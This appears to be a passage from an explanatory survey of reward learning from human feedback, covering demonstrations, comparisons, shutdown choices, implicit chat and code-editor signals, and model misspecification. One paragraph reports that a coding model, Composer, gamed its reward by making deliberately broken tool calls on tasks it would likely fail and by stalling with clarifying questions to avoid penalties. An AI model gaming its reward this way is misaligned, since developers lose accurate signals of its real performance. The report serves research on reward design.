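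In the room with the rug, again at β = 1, suppose the robot doesn't know whether reaching the goal has a weight of 5 or −5. Asking someone to compare two paths that both reach the goal would provide 0 bits, while a demonstration would provide 0.94 bits on average. Now suppose the robot knows that the weight is 5 but not whether crossing the rug has a weight of −2 and dirtying it −1, or the reverse. Another demonstration would provide only 0.05 bits, because the person will probably go around the rug in either case. Asking them to compare a path that crosses the rug with one that dirties it would provide 0.16 bits.

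Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with eight simulated maps of 25 by 25 squares. The reward depended on the squares' colours, with one weight each for red, green and blue. The learner could ask ten questions about four of the maps, and the researchers tested the result on the other four, averaging over 50 true reward functions. The learner gained a lot from demonstrations at first, but further ones soon added little. It learned more slowly from comparisons, but they eventually narrowed the possibilities further. A learner that could request either did better than one with demonstrations alone, and needed fewer questions than one with comparisons alone.

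The experiment used a simpler method than the formula. The simulated person never made mistakes, and the learner chose the question that would rule out the most reward functions. The learner scored a comparison by its least helpful answer but a demonstration by its average result. This made comparisons look less useful than they were, so the learner may have switched to them later than it should have.

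The best type of feedback also depends on how reliable people are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that demonstrations provide the most information when people are highly rational, but comparisons gain an advantage when people are noisier. A demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory, so an unreliable one often picks something that reveals little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that people's reliability may change as they tire, so a robot may need to change what it asks for partway through. A demonstration also usually takes more effort than a comparison. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) accounts for this effort and for the chance that the person will answer in the requested format.

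More generally, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, collecting demonstrations before choosing comparisons provides at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot can choose only the comparisons, so collecting them second lets it focus on whatever the demonstrations left uncertain.

Demonstrations can also mislead. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on avoiding a laptop and forget how close the cup comes to people. A learner that multiplies likelihoods will treat this as evidence that the demonstrator doesn't mind the cup being close to people. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) estimate which features the demonstrator neglected, discard what the demonstrations implied about them, and then choose comparisons by information gain. In simulations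 with a robot arm, this recovered a reward 13.0% better than the standard method's after five comparisons.

They also tested the method on 12 people. Discarding the misleading evidence improved the learned reward significantly, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. But the researchers told the participants what to want and told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study doesn't show that a robot can detect neglect in real demonstrations.

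### Choosing between a correction and the off switch

When the robot asks for one kind of feedback at a time, it is reasonable to treat the signals as independent. When people can choose the kind of feedback themselves, their choice is further evidence. Jeon and colleagues call it a meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback with probability

P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · Rᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Rⱼ),

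where Rᵢ is the average reward of the trajectories they would bring about with type i, and β₀ describes how well they choose between types. They then choose a particular signal of that type in the usual way. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of the signal.

Suppose a robot is about to cross lava to reach a goal worth 1, and it assigns equal probability to the lava carrying a penalty of 0 or 3. The person can switch it off or correct its path, but every possible correction also crosses the lava. If the person switches it off and the robot considers only the shutdown, the probability it assigns to a penalty of 3 rises to 0.77 at β = 1, as in the earlier shutdown example.

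The meta-choice, here between a correction and the off switch, also gives evidence about the lava. A correction is worth 1 if the lava is harmless and −2 if it carries a penalty of 3. The off switch lets the person stop the robot or leave it running, and the average reward of the two is 0.73 if the lava is harmless and −0.24 if it isn't. At β₀ = 1, the person chooses the off switch over a correction with probability 0.43 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. Including this choice raises the belief that the lava carries the penalty to 0.87, or to 0.98 at β₀ = 10. If a safe detour had been available, switching the robot off would instead have suggested that the person didn't want it to reach the goal.

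Jeon and colleagues tested the model on simulated maps with lava and a goal. In one layout every correction went through lava, so the person's best option was to switch the robot off, while in the other it was to correct the robot. A robot that accounted for the meta-choice ruled out more reward functions than one that didn't, and it did better in new environments. In the second layout it learned that reaching the goal mattered, because the person could have switched it off and didn't. The advantage grew with β₀ and disappeared at β₀ = 0.

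This is to be expected, because the simulated people chose their feedback according to the model and the robot knew their β₀. In another test, the researchers gave the robot the wrong β₀. The error hardly affected the robot's beliefs if the people had a moderate β₀, but if they chose the type of feedback at random, assuming a meta-choice distorted its beliefs considerably and led to worse behaviour. In the example above, a robot that assumed β₀ = 10 for such a person would be 98% sure about the lava when the evidence supports only 77%. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop the meta-choice assumption for people who are poor at choosing between types of feedback.

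People may also reach for the off switch because it is easier than moving a heavy robot arm. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding effort to the model but don't test this. The model applies only to deliberate communication. Someone who leaves a room tidy, for example, isn't choosing that over giving the robot a demonstration.

### Ranking the trajectories at hand

The product is hard to compute when it includes demonstrations, because the denominator of a demonstration's likelihood usually sums over too many trajectories. LEOPARD, the algorithm in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), uses only trajectories that the learner already has. It ranks all the learner's own attempts below good demonstrations and above failed ones.

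Suppose someone demonstrates A and B and prefers A, and the robot has tried X and Y. LEOPARD treats this as a choice of A from all four, followed by a choice of B from the remaining three. If the rewards of A, B, X and Y are 2, 1, 0 and 0, these choices have probabilities of 0.61 and 0.58 at β = 1. LEOPARD multiplies these probabilities together, along with the probability of each comparison between clips, which it treats as a choice from two options. It then fits a reward function, trains the robot on it, collects the robot's new attempts and repeats the process. The ranking assumes that the robot's attempts are always worse than the good demonstrations, which becomes false if the robot matches the demonstrator.

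Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with two baselines on four simulated tasks, using a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. The first baseline learns from the demonstrations with DeepIRL, then refines the result with the comparisons. The second, AILP, combines comparisons with a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The table shows the average true reward over 16 runs, using the best training setting for each baseline.

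| Task | LEOPARD | DeepIRL, then comparisons | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD outperformed the other methods by a wide margin in every comparison, but it was also given information about which demonstrations were better, which the other methods couldn't use. All the feedback came from simulation. The researchers also chose the amount of feedback so that LEOPARD would do moderately well with a single type of feedback, and a different amount might have suited the other methods better.

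Mixing feedback types didn't always help. On Half Cheetah, LEOPARD scored 5,650 with demonstrations and comparisons and 5,020 with demonstrations alone. On Ant, it scored 2,630 with both and 3,000 with demonstrations alone. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

### A shared belief about the reward

The product rule needs only a probability for each signal under each reward function, so the signals don't all have to be reward-rational choices. This matters for ratings, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes among six types of feedback it describes in Jeon and colleagues' terms. Its grounding function for ratings maps every rating of a trajectory to that same trajectory. All the ratings then have the same reward, so the softmax formula alone can't explain why someone gives four stars instead of one.

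Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, give each type its own formula. Comparisons and demonstrations follow softmax. For ratings, they divide the scale of rewards into bands, one for each score, and allow for noise in the person's judgement. For shutdowns, they add up how much each of the robot's actions has fallen short of the best one available, with older mistakes counting less. If the total is m, the chance of a shutdown at that moment is

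1 − exp(−λm),

where λ describes how impatient the person is. At λ = 1, this is 0.39 for a total of 0.5 and 0.86 for a total of 2. The model can therefore attribute a late shutdown to earlier mistakes, which Jeon and colleagues' recipe can't.

MAVRL approximates the belief over reward functions by variational inference. A neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. Training adjusts the network to maximise

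average log-probability of the feedback − distance from the prior belief.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for each type of feedback. The method is "amortised" because one network covers all states and actions, with no separate calculation for each. A second network estimates long-run values, which avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate reward function. An extra training term keeps the two networks consistent.

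Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL with simulated feedback in six environments. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. With all four types of feedback, MAVRL scored between 93.5 and 100. Training a separate reward function on each type and averaging the results scored only 54.9 on a grid with a cliff and 59.9 in Lunar Lander. A sampling method did no better than MAVRL on the grids and took about 155 seconds per run, while MAVRL took about 5.

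In those tests, however, the learner with four types of feedback also had more feedback in total. The next table shows results when every combination had the same total and an automated search divided that total among the types.

| Environment | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
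| Acrobot | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

Two types of feedback can evidently complement each other, but spreading a small budget over four can be worse than using one well. The best pair also has an advantage in this table because it was chosen as the best of six pairs. The low scores for all four types together may partly reflect how hard it is to find a good split of the budget, since a learner with all four could have spent almost all of it on the best pair.

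Pooling also gave some protection against unreliable feedback. When comparisons, ratings or shutdowns were less reliable than the model assumed, the learner with all four types of feedback kept at least 90% of its score on the cliff and sparse-reward grids. When demonstrations were less reliable than assumed, it kept only 38% and 50%, respectively.

### Teaching across environments

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how a teacher who knows the true reward weights can convey them with as little feedback as possible. The teacher is perfectly rational, so each piece of feedback becomes one or more inequalities.

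With any number of pieces of feedback from 1 to 20, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each demonstration implies many inequalities. Comparisons came close only with 15 or more. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the weights further than demonstrations, corrections or shutdowns, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones that no good demonstrator would show. This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' finding that comparisons are more useful later.

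Even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment, as Cao and colleagues showed for demonstrations. Larian and colleagues' algorithm, HSCOT, therefore lists every distinct inequality that the training environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the list. It then picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

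The researchers compared HSCOT with a teacher that chose the same amount of feedback at random. They generated 50 environments in each of two simulated grid domains and held out 10 for testing. In the simpler domain, the rewards learned with HSCOT led to optimal behaviour in the held-out environments for every type of feedback, while random selection always led to worse behaviour. In the other domain, which contained lava, HSCOT came close to optimal. HSCOT also used fewer environments than random selection. For demonstrations in the simpler domain, it used an average of 4.3, compared with 5.2 for random selection.

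With random selection, the learner learned more from shutdowns than from comparisons in the lava domain, although shutdowns are the weakest type of feedback in the general analysis. The simulated teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered lava, while two trajectories picked at random rarely differed in how much lava they crossed. The value of a type of feedback therefore depends on which examples the learner gets.

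HSCOT needs a teacher who knows the exact reward weights and never makes a mistake, so a robot that is still learning what someone wants can't use it to choose its evidence. The results show how much well-chosen feedback can achieve, but not that people would choose it well.

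## Implicit feedback in conversations with language models

A language-model assistant usually gives one answer instead of a list, so a conversation log contains few clicks. Chang and colleagues point out that users rarely follow the links an assistant provides, and that it is unclear what a click would mean when they do. But users react in other ways, and each reaction is a choice from an option set that nobody displays:

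| What the user does | What they could have done instead | Why the choice is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | Use the answer, ask for a specific change or give up | They may blame their own wording |
| Complains or corrects a mistake | Fix it themselves, put up with it or leave | They can only report mistakes they notice |
| Edits the answer | Keep it, ask for another or discard it | They may have changed their mind about what they want |
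| Accepts a suggested line of code | Ignore it and keep typing | They may delete it a minute later |
| Copies the answer | Read it without copying | They may want to check it elsewhere |
| Leaves or changes the subject | Thank the assistant, complain or ask for changes | They may be satisfied or have given up |
| Reads to the end | Skim or stop early | Confusing text also takes a long time to read |

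Most of these reactions take effort, which limits what a learner can infer from them. Suppose the effort of reporting a mistake lowers a user's reward by 1, and the user always chooses the best option. A complaint then shows that the user expected a corrected answer to be worth at least 1 more. If the user says nothing, the learner can infer only that any improvement the user had in mind was worth no more than 1.

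### Who reacts, and what silence means

Few users react openly, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones react, the log contains 8 favourable reactions and 10 unfavourable ones. Only 44% of the reactions are favourable, although 80% of the answers were good.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a correction that groups conversations by topic. If coding questions make up 20% of conversations but 60% of reactions, reactions to coding answers count for 20% of the overall estimate. The method assumes that within a topic, good and bad answers are equally likely to draw a reaction. If the 1,000 answers above were all about one topic, the estimate would stay at 44%, because the bias comes from unhappy users reacting more often.

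Treating silence as disapproval causes a different error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, take copying as their example. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy something:

P(copy) = P(likes the answer) × P(inclined to copy).

This has the same form as the position-based click model, with the inclination to copy replacing the chance that the user looks at a result. Suppose 70% of users like an answer to a factual question and half of those copy it, while 90% like a reply in a casual chat but only 5% of those copy it. The copy rates are 35% and 4.5%, so counting copies would rank the factual answer far higher, even though fewer users like it.

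The model also gives the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy. For the factual question, this probability falls from 0.70 to 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54. For the chat reply, it barely changes, at 0.855 / 0.955 = 0.90. Not copying an answer is weak evidence of dislike when the user probably wouldn't have copied it even if they liked it.

Wang and colleagues use these probabilities as training weights. An uncopied chat reply counts as roughly 90% of a good example and 10% of a bad one. The probabilities aren't known in advance, so the method estimates them with two small networks, one for liking and one for the inclination to copy, and updates both during training. The method is unbiased if the probabilities are right. But the copy rate alone doesn't determine them, because a rate of 4.5% could mean that many users liked an answer and few of them copied it, or that few liked it and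 nearly all of those copied it. Search engines can separate the effect of position from relevance by swapping results, but an assistant would need other evidence, such as ratings from a random sample of users. The researchers tested the method on rated answers with simulated copying, so it isn't clear how well it would separate liking from the inclination to copy in a real log.

### Extracting labels from follow-up messages

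Some users say what they think of a response, though usually while asking for something else. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such remarks in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A language model classified 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

To find more signs of approval, the researchers counted a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement". They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had reacted well to a similar exchange within two turns. They discarded the other neutral cases, which left 186,000 answers in four grades: rejected, corrected, positively engaged with and explicitly approved. These labels involve more guesswork than a thumbs-up, since a follow-up question may also mean the answer was unclear.

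The reward model learns from grades instead of pairs. For each answer it estimates the chance that the user's reaction exceeds each of the first three grades, and adds these chances to 1:

reward = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3).

If the chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

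When an assistant rightly declines a dangerous request, the user may complain, and a model trained to treat the complaint as a sign of a bad response will learn to comply. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected 572 of the 186,000 labels. With these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. On harmless requests, however, its accuracy in preferring the helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. These few corrections changed the model's behaviour on both kinds of request, which suggests that real conversations offer little evidence about which requests an assistant should refuse.

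The larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test designed to expose a preference for style over substance, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On a more general test it scored 86.0%, which was lower than most of the conventional models and well below the best score of 95.1%. Using it to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while using a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. For a given amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better reward model. The reactions therefore contain useful information about quality, at least after this much filtering.

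### Comparing an answer with hindsight

A grade shows that something was wrong with an answer but not which words were at fault. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the user's follow-up message to score each token of the answer, without a separate reward model. They call the method self-distillation because the model learns from the scores it produces after seeing the user's reaction.

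Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The model calculates the probability of each token yᵢ twice, once as it did when writing the answer and once with the next message in view. The score for the token is the log-ratio

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely.

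In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it ignored the request. Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.80 and the comma after it a probability of 0.60. When the model is also shown the complaint, these probabilities become 0.88 and 0.06. The scores are log(0.88 / 0.80) = 0.1 for "YES" and log(0.06 / 0.60) = −2.3 for the comma. Training therefore keeps the answer but discourages the model from continuing after it, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against "YES" as well.

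The method depends on how the model uses the complaint. Given the complaint, a program that merely predicted conversations would assign a higher probability to a wordy answer, because the complaint is much more likely to follow a wordy answer than a bare "YES". To avoid this, the prompt presents the complaint as a future message and instructs the model to use it as a guide for its answer. The quality of the scores therefore depends on how well the model interprets the complaint.

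Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the method to rewards. Under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model uses their messages, the log-ratio for the whole answer is

log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r is the user's hidden reward function and Z is a normalising term. On these assumptions, the training implicitly maximises that reward. Real users and models needn't satisfy them, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

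The researchers trained several models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. They used either a curated set, rich in feedback, or a random sample. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
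| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most depend on choosing conversations that contain feedback. A 4-billion-parameter model improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. Imitation helps when the text comes from an expert, but many of these answers came from older models and had disappointed users.

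The scores were close to zero when the next message was about something else, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email. The method therefore largely ignores changes of subject without needing a classifier to remove them. But it can't tell a reasonable complaint from an attempt to manipulate the model, and repeated follow-ups could teach the model to flatter, evade or mislead.

### Mouse and eye movements

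Users who send no follow-up may still leave evidence of how they read an answer. Chang and colleagues collected this kind of evidence for 1,336 questions. Their 59 workers chose unfamiliar topics and asked language models about them, while a website recorded their mouse movements and their gaze, estimated from a webcam, about ten times a second. In 695 cases, the worker compared two answers side by side.

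From each recording, the researchers calculated features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the worker reached. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the preferred answer. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. The 64% accuracy fell to 62.7% without the eye movements and to 60.9% without the mouse movements. The mouse movements were more informative partly because workers had to move the mouse to the text box to scroll through a long answer. For short answers, the predictions relied more on eye movements.

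The improvement over the 55% accuracy of text-only models is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the predictions. With every feature included, accuracy was 60.7%. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, and ordinary users may skim more.

The researchers next used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and another language model scored the results out of 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. Predictions that used mouse movements but no eye movements raised it by 0.35, and adding eye movements reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data was noisy. The workers' own stated preferences raised it by only 0.11, but this doesn't show that watching people works better than asking them,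 because the training method gave more weight to confident predictions and the stated preferences came without a measure of confidence.

The reward model needs a new recording for every answer it scores, so developers can't use it to rate answers that nobody has read. The researchers also warn that their results may encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without consent.

### Acceptances in a code editor

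Coding tools get a clearer signal, because a programmer has to accept or ignore each suggestion. The code editor Cursor's Tab feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day, predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how he and his colleagues trained the feature on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

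Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an average reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

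The method requires data from the current version of the model, since each update changes which suggestions the model makes. Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. Search researchers who learn from old logs have to correct for the ranking that produced them, but Cursor mostly avoids this problem by collecting new data.

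Jain reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. This implies that programmers accept about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. If they used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept 30 out of 79 and ignore 49 instead of 70. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. Programmers are therefore interrupted less often, but we can't tell from these figures whether the accepted code is any better.

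A more demanding measure is whether people keep what they accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of characters programmers accepted and kept by 20%. Cursor used a similar measure when it extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test in which the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

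Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the feedback. The developers had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so the model began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. Discarding unclear cases is sensible when analyzing an old log, but a model that is still learning from users can learn to produce them.

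### What users notice and models miss

Collecting reactions would be pointless if a model could find the same faults by rereading its answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether it can. They asked a larger and a smaller model to improve flawed answers, with and without a user's feedback. Some answers contained errors that the researchers had planted, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and came with simulated feedback explaining the fix. Others came from real conversations. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem:

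| Flawed answers | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The larger model could find most of the problems by itself, so the paper's title overstates the result. But feedback helped in every case. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the fix rate for planted errors by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

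Earlier work had found this kind of feedback unhelpful. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that a reward model scored answers rewritten from scratch higher than answers rewritten with a user's feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the automatic judges. In real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, they found that a language-model judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In a test with planted errors, a model was also worse at judging the answers it couldn't repair unaided. This is a reason for caution about the benchmark results above, since AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both rely on language-model judges.

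The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real conversations. In real conversations, a revised answer counted as fixed if another model rated it as doing what the user asked, which favours revisions written with access to that request. Human checks agreed well with the model's ratings for planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less for real conversations (0.24).

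### Which feedback should change the model

Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has found a fault that matters only to some people who want pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded such remarks, and their filter kept only 47.9% of the feedback it examined. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, instead divide each message into parts and use the parts in different ways.

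Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy the original request. A part of a follow-up message is a Fix if every answer in V has the property it asks for, such as being factually correct. It is a Spec if only some of them do, as when the user asks for an analogy with a kitchen. It is Null if it gives no reliable guidance about the original request, such as a request for an unrelated poem. One message can contain all three kinds.

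The model learns Fixes by self-distillation, so they become part of its normal behaviour. Specs are handled by a separately trained component, which reads the new request and the draft answer, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. Null parts produce no update.

Qwen3-8B sorted the parts from real conversations into 19% Fixes, 43% Specs and 38% Null. A learner that applied every remark to all users would therefore be wrong more often than right. In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, training on Fixes and Specs in the same way lowered the IFEval score from 69.7 to 67.6. A model evidently needs to learn when past feedback doesn't apply, because leaving out examples in which the right decision was to change nothing lowered the score to 57.6, below the untrained model's score of roughly 65.9.

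Li and colleagues also found that feedback was clear and specific enough to act on in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% of tasks with real ones. After they matched the kinds of task across the two groups, the figures were 97% and 54%. Learning methods that succeed with simulated users may therefore work less well with real ones.

A Spec may still reflect a lasting preference of one user. A single request for a shorter answer may apply only to that answer, but someone who asks for shorter answers every week probably likes them short. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) look for such patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They subtract the activations for the first answer from those for an answer after feedback, and average these differences over a user's conversations. Adding the average to the activations for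 a new question steers the answer without retraining the model. With 40 simulated users, the best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605 on new topics, which corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

### When learning on the job makes a model worse

Small errors in reading feedback can accumulate when a model keeps training on its own work. In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp studied this with small models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for simulated customers. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, it improved at first, then lost most of its gains, even when it could read the customer's reaction.

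A separate program that read only the customers' reactions did better with customers who spoke plainly. With more realistic customers, it mistook politely giving up for success, as when a customer thanked the model warmly for trying and left with nothing. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, each having learned from one to three such failures, and by then the model had almost stopped buying anything.

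Kongsilp then made the program first check whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Silence, hesitation and thanks for the effort no longer counted as approval or disapproval. The share of polite complaints and surrenders mistaken for successes fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of real acceptances recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. Four of five runs stayed close to the true-outcome version for two weeks, then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failures. They got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome version. This scarcity may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test a true-outcome version limited to two lessons a day.

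A second experiment used a customer-service benchmark in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The program correctly recognized when customers expressed thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. This can happen even if customers thank the agent more often when it succeeds. For example, if an agent succeeds 15% of the time, and customers thank it after 90% of successes and 60% of failures, then 79% of all thanks follow a failure. After 30 days of this training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%.

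In that experiment, even learning only from true successes lowered the overall score, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, where the model already succeeded most often. It improved slightly on these and got worse at the others, though the tests were small and there were only three runs. All the customers were simulated, and larger models may judge their own work better. But a larger model would still have trouble interpreting thanks from customers who can't check the result.

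## When the model of human choice is wrong

A program that takes a customer's thanks as proof of success has the wrong model of how customers behave. Every method of inferring preferences depends on a model of how people behave, and researchers call a mismatch between that model and real behaviour misspecification. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will ever remove it entirely, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. Knowing which errors do the most damage is therefore useful.

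### Options the person didn't have

A shopper buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye and they never noticed the other. A robot that assumes they compared both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives this example and compares five ways a robot can be wrong about someone's options.

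They simulated people who demonstrated the best path they could across a grid containing lava, choosing from a limited set of paths. The robot interpreted each demonstration as a choice from a different set. They then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. Each row of the table averages 24 cases, and a negative number means the error happened to help.

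| The robot's assumed set | Did the person have the best path? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

Most errors made no difference, and the median loss was zero in every row. The losses in the first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if the person would choose the same path from either set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. In practice the losses may not cancel, because a designer who tends to overlook people's limitations will keep making the error in the same direction.

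A variation on the carpet room shows why the last row is so bad. Suppose a sofa blocks the tiles, and the two remaining routes to the desk are equally long but cross the carpet once or twice. The person crosses once. The learner thinks it equally likely that they dislike the carpet, so that each crossing is worth −1, or like it, so that each is worth +1. At β = 1, its conclusion depends on the options it assumes:

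| Assumed number of crossings | Belief that the person dislikes the carpet |
|---|---|
| One or two (correct) | 0.73 |
| None, one or two | 0.50 |
| None or one | 0.27 |

The last learner has left out the route the person rejected and added one they never had. Crossing once then looks like a choice of more carpet over less, so the learner infers the opposite of the person's real preference. The largest losses in the experiment arose in the same way, when the person picked the best of a bad set of paths and the robot compared that choice only with better ones.

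Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large option set, which is more likely to include whatever the person rejected. This makes a severe error less likely but mild errors more likely. The learner in the middle row, for example, learns nothing from the walk, and a search engine that includes results nobody saw in its assumed option set will undervalue those results.

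The researchers mostly drew the option sets at random, but real limitations aren't random. In one more realistic test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although the best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That small misunderstanding made the robot's result worse by 0.67. The experiments also left out cases in which the person does something the robot's model treats as impossible. These cases are less dangerous because the robot can detect that its model is wrong and switch to a safe behavior.

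### Options that are nearly the same

A learner can know all the options and still mistakenly count near-duplicates as separate choices, as in the repainted buses example. Suppose two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on each side. Adding two near-copies of the path on the right lowers the softmax probability of going left from 0.50 to 0.25. This problem is harder to avoid with movement, because possible paths form a continuum that is more crowded in some places than in others.

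Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is. In their model, LESS,

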